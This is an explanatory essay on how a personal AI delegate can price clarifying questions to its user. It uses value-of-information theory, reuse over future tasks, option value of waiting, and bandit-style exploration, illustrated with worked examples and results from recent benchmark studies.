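# The long-run value of a personal AI delegate's questions to its user

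## What a delegate gains from asking its user

A personal AI delegate is an AI system that makes decisions for one user across many tasks, such as answering invitations, booking travel, reordering household goods or choosing which messages deserve a reply. Users delegate these tasks because they don't want to do them themselves, and they seldom state everything the delegate needs to know. For example, someone who asks for a restaurant table for four on Friday doesn't mention price, noise or the guest who doesn't eat fish. The delegate fills these gaps using its user model, which consists of stored facts, rules and probabilities about what the user would choose.

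When a delegate has little relevant information about its user, it can guess or ask. A question here means any request that needs the user's attention before the delegate acts, whether an open query, a choice between two options or a draft awaiting approval. The burden of a question is the effort, interruption and disclosure it requires of the user. Disclosure is part of the burden because some answers are private, and a user may prefer a slightly worse booking to explaining a medical condition.

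Suppose the delegate asks whether to accept a former colleague's invitation for Thursday evening. The reply settles that decision, and it is also evidence about how the user treats evening invitations, which the delegate can use next month without asking again. The question therefore has a current-task value, which is the expected gain for the current decision, and a reuse value, which is the expected gain for all later tasks that use the answer. Both values exclude the question cost, and they can differ widely. A question about a working lunch may matter little today but inform two hundred later lunches, while the choice of cabin on a honeymoon cruise matters a good deal once and hardly ever again.

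Decision theorists worked out how to price current-task value sixty years ago, and recent experiments with language models use their method almost unchanged.

### The price of information

"Information Value Theory", a 1966 article by the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard, shows how to calculate what information is worth (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). Claude Shannon's earlier measure of information depends only on probabilities, but someone making a decision also needs to know what is at stake. Howard pointed out that, by Shannon's measure, losing one's whole fortune on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry equal information if they are equally likely.

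His measure compares two situations. In one, the decision maker picks the best action on present knowledge. In the other, the information arrives before the choice, and the decision maker picks the best action in the light of it. Writing "utility" for a number that says how good an outcome is:

**Value of information = expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action without the answer**

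The term for "after the answer" is an average over the possible answers, because the delegate doesn't yet know which one it will hear. The calculation takes the value of the best action for each answer and weights it by the current probability of hearing that answer. If every possible answer would lead to the same action, the value of asking is zero, however interesting the answer might be.

Howard's worked example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost lies somewhere between 0 and 1, every value equally likely, and the lowest rival bid lies somewhere between 0 and 2. The company wins if it bids below the rival, and then earns its bid minus its cost. Without more information, its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would raise that to 28/96, a gain of 1/96. Learning the rival's bid instead would double expected profit to 54/96.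 The rival's bid has only twice as wide a range as the company's cost, but learning it is worth 27 times as much, because the company can then bid just under the rival, or stay out when the rival's bid is too low to be worth beating.

Real sources of information are imperfect, so Howard treated the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what any study or consultant could be worth. The same limit applies to users, who misread questions, answer in haste and change their minds. A delegate that treats each reply as certain will overestimate the value of its questions.

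In the bidding case, knowing both the company's cost and the rival's bid is worth 29/96, which is more than the sum of their separate values. This is because knowing the cost is worth 1/96 by itself but 2/96 to a company that already knows the rival's bid. One-step lookahead leaves out this extra value because it values each question as if it were the last one the delegate could ask. A delegate that uses it can therefore reject two questions in turn that would have been worth asking as a pair.

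A delegate should ask when the value of information exceeds the question cost, with both measured in the same units. This rule differs from the more obvious policy of asking whenever confidence is low. Suppose a delegate is 90% sure of a choice, a mistake would lose 10 units, and the question cost is 0.6. A reliable answer removes a 10% chance of losing 10, so it is worth 1, and the delegate should ask. If a mistake would lose only 1, a reliable answer at the same confidence is worth 0.1, and the delegate should go ahead without asking.

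### Language models as estimators

In the bidding case every probability is given, but a delegate that works in ordinary language has to obtain them. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the language model itself.

The agent starts with a set of candidate intentions, such as the diseases a patient might have or the attitudes a traveller might take to price. It prompts the model to assign each a probability, then computes the expected utility of acting at once. Next it considers a handful of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, which keep the list of possible answers short. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each intention would reply, and the agent combines these predictions into a probability for each answer. The agent then appends each imagined exchange to the conversation and has the model re-estimate the probabilities of the intentions,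 which shows the best action after that answer. A question's net value is the expected utility of acting after the user replies, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of acting now and a fixed penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, updates on the real reply and repeats the procedure until no question has a positive net value, at which point it acts.

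Dong and colleagues tried this with two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, in four domains:

- In an animal version of Twenty Questions, the agent picks one of 100 animals, and a correct guess earns 1.
- In medical diagnosis, it picks one of 15 diseases on the basis of records of real doctor-patient chats, and a correct diagnosis earns 10.
- In flight recommendation, it sees five earlier choices by a traveller and predicts which of three new flights the traveller will prefer.
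- In online shopping, it buys a product after the researchers have stripped details such as size and colour from the request.

The other methods either never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked whenever the model decided to, or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers tuned the fixed number and the threshold for each setting, but their value-of-information agent had no such parameter.

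They report that it matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions, by as much as 1.36 utility points in what they describe as high-cost settings. That largest gain comes from Gemini-2.5-Flash on the two guessing games combined, where they varied the cost of a question:

| Cost per question | Best tuned rival | Value-of-information agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) | 8.64 | +0.34 |
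| 0.02 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 (five questions) | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 (no questions) | −0.96 | −0.96 |

So the best result falls in the middle of the range, and the agent lost at the two highest costs. An agent with accurate estimates should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, since it can always decline to ask. At 0.20, this agent asked questions that were not worth their cost, which suggests that the model's estimates of their value were too high. Dong and colleagues did find the model's probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because a fuller table in their appendix gives 4.05 against 3.79, a margin of 0.26, for the same model, games and cost of 0.05.

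The flight and shopping tasks are closer to a delegate's work because the agent has to find out what the user likes. With GPT-4.1 and a question penalty of 0.05, the agent scored 0.25 on flights, modestly above the best rival's 0.22. On shopping it scored 0.52, slightly below the 0.54 of an agent that bought without asking anything.

The clearest advantage of the value-of-information method is that it asks more when the stakes are higher. In one pair of games with a question cost of 0.05, its agent stopped asking about a low-value animal while the confidence-threshold method continued to a seventeenth question. In the diagnosis game, the threshold method stopped at 90% confidence with the wrong disease. At that point, the value-of-information agent still estimated that another question was worth 0.70, fourteen times its cost, and kept asking.

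These experiments used benchmark tasks without live users, and the researchers chose a penalty that was the same for every question. They acknowledge that real mental effort is harder to model. The tenth question in an hour probably annoys a user more than the first, and a flat penalty doesn't reflect that.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule but also accounts for users objecting after the fact, which matters in everyday delegation. If the user can easily correct a draft, producing one is itself a way to learn what the user wants. The paper's method, REVOIR, therefore compares asking first with acting and perhaps being corrected, and weighs the downsides of each. When the simulated user could correct wrong answers in a test on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR needed fewer clarifications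 in total (questions plus corrections), while every other method needed more. This approach is poorly suited to a dinner invitation, because withdrawing an acceptance does some harm to the user's standing with the host.

Another test of REVOIR used simulated household cooking, where each simulated user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. When its prompt included the preferences of a set of example users, REVOIR satisfied 59% of those users' preferences and 56% of other users'. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an agent that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR. Each question lowered the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where full satisfaction scores 1, so REVOIR held back questions mostly because it estimated that more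 answers would not improve the plan. This is encouraging evidence that a language model can recognise a useless question, but we can't infer much from it about how the method would treat an impatient user.

Longer reasoning alone did not produce the same judgement. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave ordinary reasoning agents more computation, they asked for fewer clarifications, and the agents' answers did not consistently improve.

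Both methods look one step ahead, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their own estimate "myopic". They hope for versions that plan several questions together. Such versions would solve the problem with paired questions in the bidding case, but this change would not by itself include reuse value, because the calculation would still end with the current task.

### One recurring invitation

A small example shows that omission. Suppose a delegate must accept or decline each invitation of one recurring kind, such as evening events hosted by people in the user's trade. The user would accept some fraction of them, depending on mood, workload and other things the delegate cannot observe. The delegate initially treats every fraction from none to all as equally likely. A wrong choice in either direction reduces the value to the user by 1, and a question reduces it by 0.6. The user answers truthfully,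 and the answer settles the current invitation. When the delegate does not ask, it never learns whether it chose well.

With every acceptance rate equally likely, the chance that the user wants this particular invitation is one half. If the delegate decides alone, it is wrong half the time, for an expected loss of 0.5. If it asks, it makes no mistake. The answer is therefore worth 0.5 to this decision, and the question costs 0.6. By the rule, the delegate should not ask. (If the user's answers were right only nine times in ten, asking would save 0.4, and the case against it would be stronger.)

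The rule will never recommend a question later, either. Let *p* be the probability that the user would accept. A delegate that makes the likelier choice is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller, which is at most one half. A question about a single invitation is therefore never worth more than 0.5, whatever the state of the user model. With a penalty of 0.6 for asking, the delegate never asks, and it knows no more about the user at the hundredth invitation than it did at the first.

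This is correct if each invitation is judged on its own. Over a hundred invitations, a delegate that never asks can expect to lose 50, while one that asks every time loses 60. But these totals count each answer's value only for the invitation it was about. A user who says yes to this invitation is more likely to say yes to the next, and after a few replies the delegate might guess well enough to stop asking. The value of the first question therefore includes how much its answer helps with later invitations.

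## Pricing a question over every task that will use the answer

Counting that later help takes one change to the value-of-information rule. The delegate estimates how much the answer would improve each task within its horizon, which is the number of future decisions over which it counts the benefit. It adds those gains to the gain on the current task and subtracts the question cost once, because the user answers only once:

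**Net value of a question = current-task value + sum of expected gains on later tasks − question cost**

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an airline seat in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*. A user asks an agent to book a hotel, and the agent doesn't know which seat the user prefers on a plane. The answer wouldn't affect the hotel booking, but it would improve every later flight booking by 0.05. The penalty for asking is 0.15. If the user later books four flights, the answer adds 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, for a net gain of 0.05.

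As with the recurring invitation, an agent that values only the current task never asks, because the gain of 0.05 on any one flight is less than the question cost of 0.15. Over forty flights, it gives up a total gain of 2.00 to avoid a single question cost of 0.15. Wang and colleagues state the general result that if the gain on the current task stays below the question cost in every situation the agent reaches, the agent never asks, however long it serves the user. They call this an elementary consequence of the definitions. The result is useful because it identifies which preferences such an agent will miss.

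When an answer brings the same gain *g* each time the delegate uses it, and the question costs *C*, the rule reduces to a break-even count for questions that don't affect the current task:

**Ask if the expected number of later uses is greater than C / g**

For the seat, C / g is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3, so four flights are enough and three only break even. A preference about meeting times with the same C, but which improves each meeting by only 0.01, needs more than 15 meetings, which some office workers have in a week. The number of uses is an expected value, so four flights that have a 50% chance of happening count as two, too few to justify asking in advance.

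The recurring invitation differs slightly from the seat because one reply is only partial evidence of how the user feels about evening events. If every acceptance rate is equally likely at the start, the user has a two-thirds chance of treating the next invitation the same way as this one. A delegate that follows the first reply is therefore wrong one third of the time instead of half the time, and gains one sixth on each later invitation. The first question gains 0.5 now and about 0.17 on each later invitation. Asking subtracts 0.6, so a single later invitation is enough to justify the question. With 99 still to come, the question gains 17.0 before the 0.6 is subtracted.

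These sums treat each preference separately, but preferences interact. Knowing that a user always flies business class may make it less valuable to ask which seat they prefer, because fewer seats remain to choose between. A delegate should therefore recalculate the value of its remaining questions after each answer.

### An early version for office interruptions

Kapoor and Horvitz's *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling* (2007) applies this trade-off to BusyBody, a Microsoft Research program that predicts how disruptive it would be to interrupt an office worker. BusyBody logs typing, open windows, calendar entries and sounds of conversation. From time to time it opens a small window asking whether the user is busy, and it learns from the replies. Other software uses its predictions to decide whether to deliver an alert at once or hold it back. The question is itself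 an interruption, so it disrupts the user most when they are busy.

Kapoor and Horvitz price each question, which they call a probe, as follows:

**VOP_k = k × (EVS_new − EVS) − C_probe**

- **VOP_k** is the value of probing, or the net value of asking now if the system counts the benefit over the next *k* alerts.
- **EVS** is the expected value of the system per alert with its present user model, compared with delivering every alert immediately.
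- **EVS_new** is the same quantity after the user has answered. The system can't know the answer in advance, so it retrains the model once as if the user had said "busy" and once as if the user had said "not busy". It then averages the two results using its current probabilities.
- **C_probe** is the expected cost of interrupting the user with the question.

*k* multiplies the term in brackets, which is the improvement per alert. If an answer would add 0.02 per alert and asking subtracts 1, the question is worthwhile when more than 50 alerts are still to come. The system therefore asks many questions early on when *k* is large and rarely asks when *k* is small. In the invitation example, *k* is 99 and the term in brackets is one sixth.

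Kapoor and Horvitz tested the formula on two weeks of recorded activity from a program manager and a developer. An earlier version of BusyBody had asked both people at random times whether they were busy, so the researchers could replay the record under each policy to see what the system would have asked and learned. They reserved a fifth of the data for testing and set *k* to the length of the whole record. They assumed every alert was non-urgent. Holding back an alert saved 4 units if the user was busy and lost 3 if the user was free. The penalty for asking a question was 8 units when the user was busy and 1 otherwise.

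| When the system asked | Manager: questions | Manager: accuracy | Manager: net gain | Developer: questions | Developer: accuracy | Developer: net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of probing, with a store of recent unlabelled activity | 6 | 67.90% | +100 | 3 | 92.31% | +66 |
| Value of probing, without that store | 12 | 62.96% | +42 | 3 | 84.62% | +59 |
| When the prediction was uncertain | 88 | 66.67% | −371 | 24 | 80.77% | −79 |
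| At random, half the time | 169 | 59.26% | −812 | 36 | 69.23% | −200 |

The best version asked the manager 6 questions and the developer 3, for net gains of 100 and 66. Random questioning asked them 169 and 36, for losses of 812 and 200. Asking the manager whenever the prediction was uncertain gave almost the same accuracy as the best version, which asked 82 fewer questions, so nearly all of the difference in net gain came from the number of questions. The size of the losses therefore depends heavily on the penalties the researchers assigned to interruptions. The accuracy figures are also rough. The developer's percentages are consistent with a test set of just 26 cases, in which one case changes the result by almost four points.

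Results were more mixed in a two-week field study with live users. *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008) reports that 37 colleagues each used one of four versions of BusyBody. The value-of-probing version asked an average of 16 questions a day, not significantly fewer than the 21 asked by random questioning. A second value-based version could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted the user's situation and bring them back later. It asked fewer than 5 questions a day, significantly fewer than any other version. By the end of the study, its predictions were right 70% of the time after 36 questions, while random questioning had reached 66% after 256. Pricing alone helped much less in live use than the replay had suggested, and the number of questions fell sharply only when the system could also judge which old answers still applied.

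### Estimating reuse with a language model

BusyBody always asks the same question, but a personal delegate can ask many different questions and handles many kinds of task. Wang and colleagues' method, Active Preference Acquisition, estimates the value of a question in four steps.

1. **Find the gaps.** The agent has a public catalogue of preferences a user might hold, such as seat, hotel budget or meeting hours. A language model picks up to ten that the agent doesn't know and writes a question for each. It leaves out anything the user has already stated or refused to discuss.
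2. **Forecast the tasks.** The language model weighs how likely each family of tasks is, such as flights, restaurants or meetings. The program turns the weights into probabilities and multiplies them by the number of tasks still to come.
3. **Measure the gain on sample tasks.** Each family has three sample tasks, which the researchers generated without looking at any test user. For each possible answer, the agent's ordinary decision procedure picks the best option with and without that answer, and the program records the difference in utility. It averages the differences over the possible answers.
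4. **Choose within a budget.** The program multiplies the gain in each family by the forecast number of tasks, adds up the families and subtracts the costs of effort and disclosure. It asks the question with the highest net value per unit of asking cost, updates the user model and recalculates. It stops when no remaining question has a positive value or when the budget for that interaction runs out.

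Suppose ten tasks remain and the forecast gives each a 30% chance of being a flight, so three flights are expected. The seat preference matters in two of the three sample flights, and knowing it raises utility by 0.10 on average in those two. The estimated reuse value is 3 × 2/3 × 0.10 = 0.20.

The third step calculates how much a question is worth instead of relying on a language model's rating of its importance. A question about the user's favourite colour has an estimated value of zero if no sample task turns out better when the agent has the answer, even if the fact seems useful. The method keeps unasked questions and scores them again at the next opportunity, so a question that scores low now can still be asked later.

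### What the simulated users gained

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ActiveWebPref, their own benchmark of simulated users. Each user has 27 attributes, about half of them hidden from the agent at the start, and gives the agent up to 20 tasks from 16 families across travel, dining, shopping, scheduling and work. Some attributes never affect any task. The simulated user answers direct questions exactly but refuses the most sensitive ones, and a refused question still takes effort. Because the researchers know every hidden preference, they can calculate the utility of each choice on a scale from 0 to 1.

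Their main comparison is with an agent that uses the same decision procedure, prices and estimates of what a user might prefer, but values each question only for the current task. They also adapted the language-model method of Dong and colleagues, but it scored lower than this agent, so they kept the agent as the main comparison. The table gives averages for 180 users over ten tasks. The oracle is a reference policy that has access to the hidden answers and all future tasks.

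| Policy | Questions asked | Utility before costs | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Current-task valuation | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| Active Preference Acquisition | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Oracle | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

Active Preference Acquisition beat current-task valuation by only 0.091. After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value was 0.0615, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The method also had one chance to ask a question before the first task arrived, and the current-task agent did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting an answer's value for later tasks.

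Asking everything did much worse than asking nothing, but this result depends on the short horizon. Over 20 tasks, Wang and colleagues report that asking everything scored 12.153 for a group of 120 users, only 0.28 below the 12.437 for asking nothing. The answers added about 0.105 per task, against a one-off penalty of about 2.4 for asking. If that rate held, asking everything would overtake asking nothing after about 23 tasks. A delegate might handle that many in a few weeks, although thirteen questions at the outset could drive some users away before then.

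The oracle needed only 2.1 questions to match the raw utility of asking everything, so choosing the right questions matters far more than asking many. Language models chose poorly when they only ranked the unknown facts by importance. When that ranking was held to the question budget Active Preference Acquisition had used for each user, it scored 6.188, worse than not asking at all.

The case for counting reuse is clearer for preferences like the airline seat, where no single task justifies the question but all the tasks together do. Wang and colleagues counted the missing preferences that were worth acquiring at the start and fit the budget. The share worth acquiring only because the answer would be reused was 21.2% over ten tasks and 34.4% (198 of 576) over 20. Of those 198 preferences, current-task valuation acquired 5.1% and Active Preference Acquisition acquired 80.3%.

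When the agent valued questions only by their benefit to the current task, it asked about cuisine only because another answer had made that question more valuable. The expected gain from asking was initially at most 0.070 on any one task, just below the question's cost of 0.075. Once the agent knew how far the user would travel to a restaurant, the expected gain rose to 0.095, and the agent asked.

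However, acquiring more preferences does not always bring users more utility. The oracle acquired only 44.9% of the preferences that were worth asking about because of reuse, fewer than Active Preference Acquisition, yet its users gained more utility from them (0.369 on average, compared with 0.307). The method's initial estimates identify preferences that are worth asking about on average, while the oracle can select the ones that will change a particular user's outcomes. Over ten tasks, 39% of the method's questions brought no benefit, compared with 3% of the oracle's.

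Among the 120 users who had at least one such preference, counting reuse raised net utility over 20 tasks by 0.263, a statistically significant gain (Holm p = 0.021). Over 10 tasks, the corresponding group of 71 users gained 0.148, which was not statistically significant. Another sample consisted of the 60 users with the most preferences of this kind, selected from 16,560 additional generated users. Results for this sample show what happens when reuse matters unusually often and reveal little about a typical user.

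| Tasks served | Advantage over current-task valuation, 180 users | Advantage, 60 selected users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.011 | −0.017 |
| 3 | −0.021 | −0.015 |
| 5 | −0.004 | +0.030 |
| 10 | +0.091 | +0.354 |
| 20 | +0.175 | +1.296 |

For the 180 users, the advantage is not significant in any single row of this table after correction, but its growth from 1 task to 20 is (Holm p = 0.033). For the selected users, the advantages at 10 and 20 tasks are both significant. Counting reuse brought no clear benefit to either group up to about five tasks, as expected when few answers have been reused enough to justify asking for them.

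### Asking now or at first use

The reuse formula shows whether a question is worth asking, but the delegate need not ask it immediately. While booking the hotel, the delegate could decide that the seat preference is worth knowing and still wait until the user needs a flight. It should then count that flight and the three expected to follow, which are together worth 0.20. Under current-task valuation, the delegate would also wait for the flight, but it would count only that flight and so would not ask.

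Waiting has an advantage when the future is uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user will take a job that involves four flights, and otherwise the user won't fly at all. The two options compare as follows:

- Asking now costs 0.15 for certain and brings 0.20 half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.15 = **−0.05**.
- Asking at the first flight brings 0.20 and costs 0.15, but only if the user flies, so it is worth 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.15) = **0.025**.

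If *p* is the probability that the flights happen, waiting is better by (1 − *p*) × *C*, the expected burden of asking a question whose answer is never used. When the flights are certain, the two options are worth the same.

Asking the user a question is like making an irreversible investment, because the delegate can't give back the attention it has used, and waiting reveals whether the relevant task will arise. Economists call the benefit of waiting for such information the option value of waiting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) shows that the rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs leaves out this value when an investment is irreversible. In a lecture example by the economist Jinhua Zhao, a project costs $84 and will earn either $5 or $15 a year, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, investing now is worth $16 on average. Waiting a year to learn the income,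 and investing only if it is $15, is worth $30.

The results from ActiveWebPref fit this reasoning. For preferences worth asking about only because the answer would be reused, the oracle never asked before the first task that used them. Its program chose to wait whenever waiting did no harm, so this shows that early questions were unnecessary for these preferences, but not that they were harmful. Over 20 tasks, Active Preference Acquisition asked about 46.5% of these preferences before their first use. The oracle's advantage over current-task valuation on these preferences therefore came from counting all later uses of an answer, since both asked only when a relevant task arrived.

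Waiting loses its advantage if the delegate won't be able to ask later. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Ask Now, Use Later* around this case, with the user offline during the later tasks. In the seat example, suppose the chance of four flights is 90%. Asking now is worth 0.03, and waiting to ask at the first flight is worth 0.045. But if the delegate has to book the first flight while the user is asleep, and can ask only before the second, the three remaining uses bring 0.15. That only covers the question cost, so waiting is worth nothing and the delegate should ask now.

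Asking early can also be better when a question costs the user less now than it would later. If the question would still be worth asking later, the delegate should ask now when today's cost is less than the later cost multiplied by the probability that the answer will be used. With a 50% chance of flights and a later cost of 0.15, the delegate should ask now if the cost is below 0.075. A question about seats might cost that little while the user is already filling in travel details. In the BusyBody replay, interrupting a busy user cost eight times as much as interrupting a free one. At that ratio, asking while the user is free is better than waiting until they are busy if the chance of needing the answer is above one in eight.

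A question may also be less disruptive after the event. Kapoor and Horvitz suggest waiting until the user is free and then asking about the earlier situation, though they note that the user's account may become less accurate with delay. A delegate would book the flight on its best guess and ask about the seat that evening, giving up the answer's benefit for that flight in order to interrupt the user less.

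A limit on the total asking cost per interaction can make an agent ask some questions earlier. In one ActiveWebPref case, a task called for both a travel distance and a meal budget, with asking costs of 0.2 and 0.4. The limit was 0.5, so the oracle asked about the distance one task earlier. This happened only twice in each of the main sets of runs. The limit had a larger effect on questions with an asking cost above 0.5, which the agent could never ask. Over 20 tasks, this excluded 26 preferences that would have been worth asking about because the answers could be reused. Wang and colleagues suggest a budget that accumulates across interactions, which would suit a delegate better because unused budget could go toward a later question with a high asking cost.

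### How far to trust the forecast

The formula needs a forecast of future tasks, and the evidence that language models can supply a useful one is weak. When Wang and colleagues replaced the model's forecast with equal weights for all 16 task families, net utility went from 6.755 to 6.760, so the forecast's information about the individual user brought no measurable benefit. By contrast, removing the penalty for asking from the calculation lowered net utility by 0.257.

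The researchers offer two possible explanations. The benchmark may spread tasks so evenly that equal weights are already close to correct, or the small language model they used, Qwen3-8B, may be a poor forecaster. If the benchmark is the reason, the result won't carry over to real users, whose tasks are much less even. Equal weights would be a poor fit for someone who flies every week and never books restaurants. A record of past tasks would probably reveal this without a language model, and BusyBody already used recent activity to represent the user's future.

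A simpler policy that ignored how often each preference would matter also did fairly well. It ranked questions by the largest gain they offered in any one task family and, with the same budget as the full method, reached a net utility of 6.683. That is 0.072 below the full method, a small but statistically significant difference. The simpler policy also ignored costs when ranking questions, so the gap doesn't measure the value of frequency estimates alone. A new delegate with almost no record of its user's tasks could reasonably start with this kind of ranking, as long as it also checks that each question has a plausible chance of being worth its cost.

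### Choosing the horizon and allowing for change

The horizon is partly a choice, and it can change whether the delegate asks. If a user flies four times a year, a delegate that looks six months ahead expects to use the seat preference twice and doesn't ask, while one that looks a full year ahead expects to use it four times and asks. Kapoor and Horvitz let the user choose the horizon, but few users will know what number to give. In their own studies, Kapoor and Horvitz used very different horizons, the whole record in the replay and half an hour in the field.

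Health economists face the same problem when they decide whether a clinical trial is worth its cost, because the value of the result depends on how many future patients it will affect. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size*, a study of alcohol interventions for HIV patients in East Africa, found that removing all uncertainty about the intervention was worth up to $14.8 million if it would be used for 20 years. With only 5 or 10 years of use, the information was worth nothing at any price per year of healthy life within the range recommended for the region.

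Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, describes how analysts multiply the value of information for one patient by the number of patients the decision will affect, giving less weight to patients in later years. The number of years to count depends on events that nobody can predict well, such as price cuts and new treatments. Analysts have used periods from 5 to 15 years, and Vervaart recommends testing how the choice changes the result. A delegate can do the same by estimating a question's value over a short and a long horizon. If the question is worth asking over both, the exact horizon doesn't matter. If it is worth asking only over the long one, and waiting does no harm, the delegate can hold the question until a task needs the answer.

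The value of a question also depends on how long its answer stays true. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a seat preference remains true from one flight to the next, and that an outdated answer brings no gain. Four flights then provide 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 2.95 expected uses instead of 4. This is below the break-even count of 3, so the question is no longer worth asking. More flights help only up to a point, because the expected number of valid uses can never exceed 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. A question that needs more than five uses to break even is therefore not worth asking about a preference that changes this quickly.

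This calculation overstates the value of the answer, because outdated information can do harm. A user who liked window seats may need the aisle after a knee operation. A delegate that keeps booking window seats then serves that user worse than one that never asked and chose seats at random, so the expected gain on later flights can be negative.

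## Deciding when to stop asking: bandit and active-learning rules

The reuse formula shows whether one more question is worth asking. A delegate must decide this again after every reply, because each answer improves the user model and changes how much the next answer can add. A delegate that stops too early will guess badly for years, while one that stops too late burdens the user more than its better guesses help. This is the problem of exploration, which means accepting a loss now to learn something that improves later decisions.

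The usual mathematical model of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. The gambler sees the payout from every pull, so each pull also tests that machine. But if a delegate declines an invitation without asking, the user may never hear of the event, and the delegate then never learns whether the user would have gone. Which theory applies to a delegate therefore depends on what it learns when it acts without asking.

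### What acting alone reveals

In the recurring-invitation example, the loss is 1 for a wrong choice and 0.6 for a question, and every acceptance rate is equally likely at the start. Statisticians write this starting belief as Beta(1, 1). Each "accept" adds one to the first number and each "decline" adds one to the second. The probability that the user would accept the next invitation is the first number divided by the sum of both. After one "accept", the belief is Beta(2, 1) and the probability is 2/3.

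If the user always corrects a wrong choice, the delegate learns the right answer for every invitation, because silence means it chose correctly. Asking adds no information that would help with later invitations, and its value for the current one is at most 0.5, so the delegate should never ask. Its expected loss over a hundred invitations is 26.2. Even a delegate that knew the exact acceptance rate would lose 25 on average, because it still couldn't tell which invitations the user would turn down.

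Most users complain about some errors and let others pass. If the user complains about a share *q* of wrong choices, silence is weak evidence that the delegate chose well. Acting alone on the first invitation then lowers the expected error rate on later ones from 1/2 to 1/2 − *q*/6. Asking lowers it to 1/3. The question is worth only what it adds to the free evidence:

**Gain on each later invitation = (1 − q) / 6**

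The answer also saves 0.5 on the current invitation, which leaves 0.1 of the question cost for later invitations to cover.

| Share of errors the user complains about | Gain per later invitation | Later invitations needed to justify the first question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 1 |
| Half | 0.083 | 2 |
| Nine in ten | 0.017 | 7 |
| All | 0 | No number is enough |

The delegate has to estimate *q* accurately, because if it treats silence as approval and the user rarely complains, it will overestimate how much evidence it has and ask too few questions.

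Feedback can also depend on which action the delegate takes. A user who attends an event finds out whether it was dull, but not if the delegate declined it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) study this one-sided feedback in *Apple Tasting*. The name comes from sorting apples, where the sorter finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it instead of throwing it away. One of their examples is a spam filter, since users often don't check the messages it removes. A delegate that chooses which messages deserve a reply has the same problem with the messages it ignores.

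Under one-sided feedback, the delegate can also learn by accepting an invitation it would otherwise decline. At the start, accepting reveals the truth and loses 0.5 on average, compared with 0.6 for a question, so it is the better experiment. After one "decline", the delegate expects accepting to be wrong two times in three. A trial then loses 0.67 on average, which is more than the loss from asking. As the delegate grows surer that the user dislikes these events, the expected loss from a trial keeps rising, while the loss from a question stays at 0.6.

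A delegate with a backlog can also decide which case to handle first. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that makes this choice with the same one-sided feedback.

### Why one-step lookahead stops too soon

From here on, the user says nothing unless the delegate asks. The first question is worth asking even if only one invitation follows, and it leaves a later error rate of 1/3. If the user replied "accept", should the delegate ask again at the next invitation?

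With probability 2/3 the user says "accept" again, the belief becomes Beta(3, 1), and the later error rate is 1/4. With probability 1/3 the user says "decline", the belief becomes Beta(2, 2), and the later error rate is 1/2. On average, the later error rate is

**2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3**

which is exactly what it was before. Neither reply would change what the delegate does. After another "accept" it goes on accepting, and after a "decline" the evidence is evenly split, so it may as well go on accepting. The answer is worth 1/3 to the current invitation and nothing to later ones, and the question costs 0.6. One-step lookahead therefore stops here, whether ten more invitations are coming or ten million.

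Two answers together can change the delegate's behaviour. The best two-step plan is to ask now, and to ask again at the following invitation only if the user says "decline". Compared with accepting everything from now on, its costs and gains are:

- Asking now costs 0.6 and saves an expected 1/3 of a mistake, a net cost of 0.267.
- One time in three the user says "decline" and the delegate asks again. That costs 0.6 and saves half a mistake, a net cost of 0.1. Averaged over all cases, this adds 0.033, for a total of 0.3.
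- When the delegate does ask again, the later error rate falls from 1/2 to 2/5. This gain of 1/10 happens one time in three, so it is worth 1/30 on each later invitation.

The plan produces a net gain when *n*/30 is greater than 0.3, so more than 9 invitations must follow the two it covers. If the hundred invitations began with the first question, 97 follow, and the net gain is 97/30 − 0.3 = 2.93.

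The same pattern continues as answers accumulate. If the delegate asks a fixed number of questions and then stops, its later error rate is:

| Answers received | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later error rate | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 2/7 |

Every second answer adds nothing by itself, because the most it can do is produce a tie.

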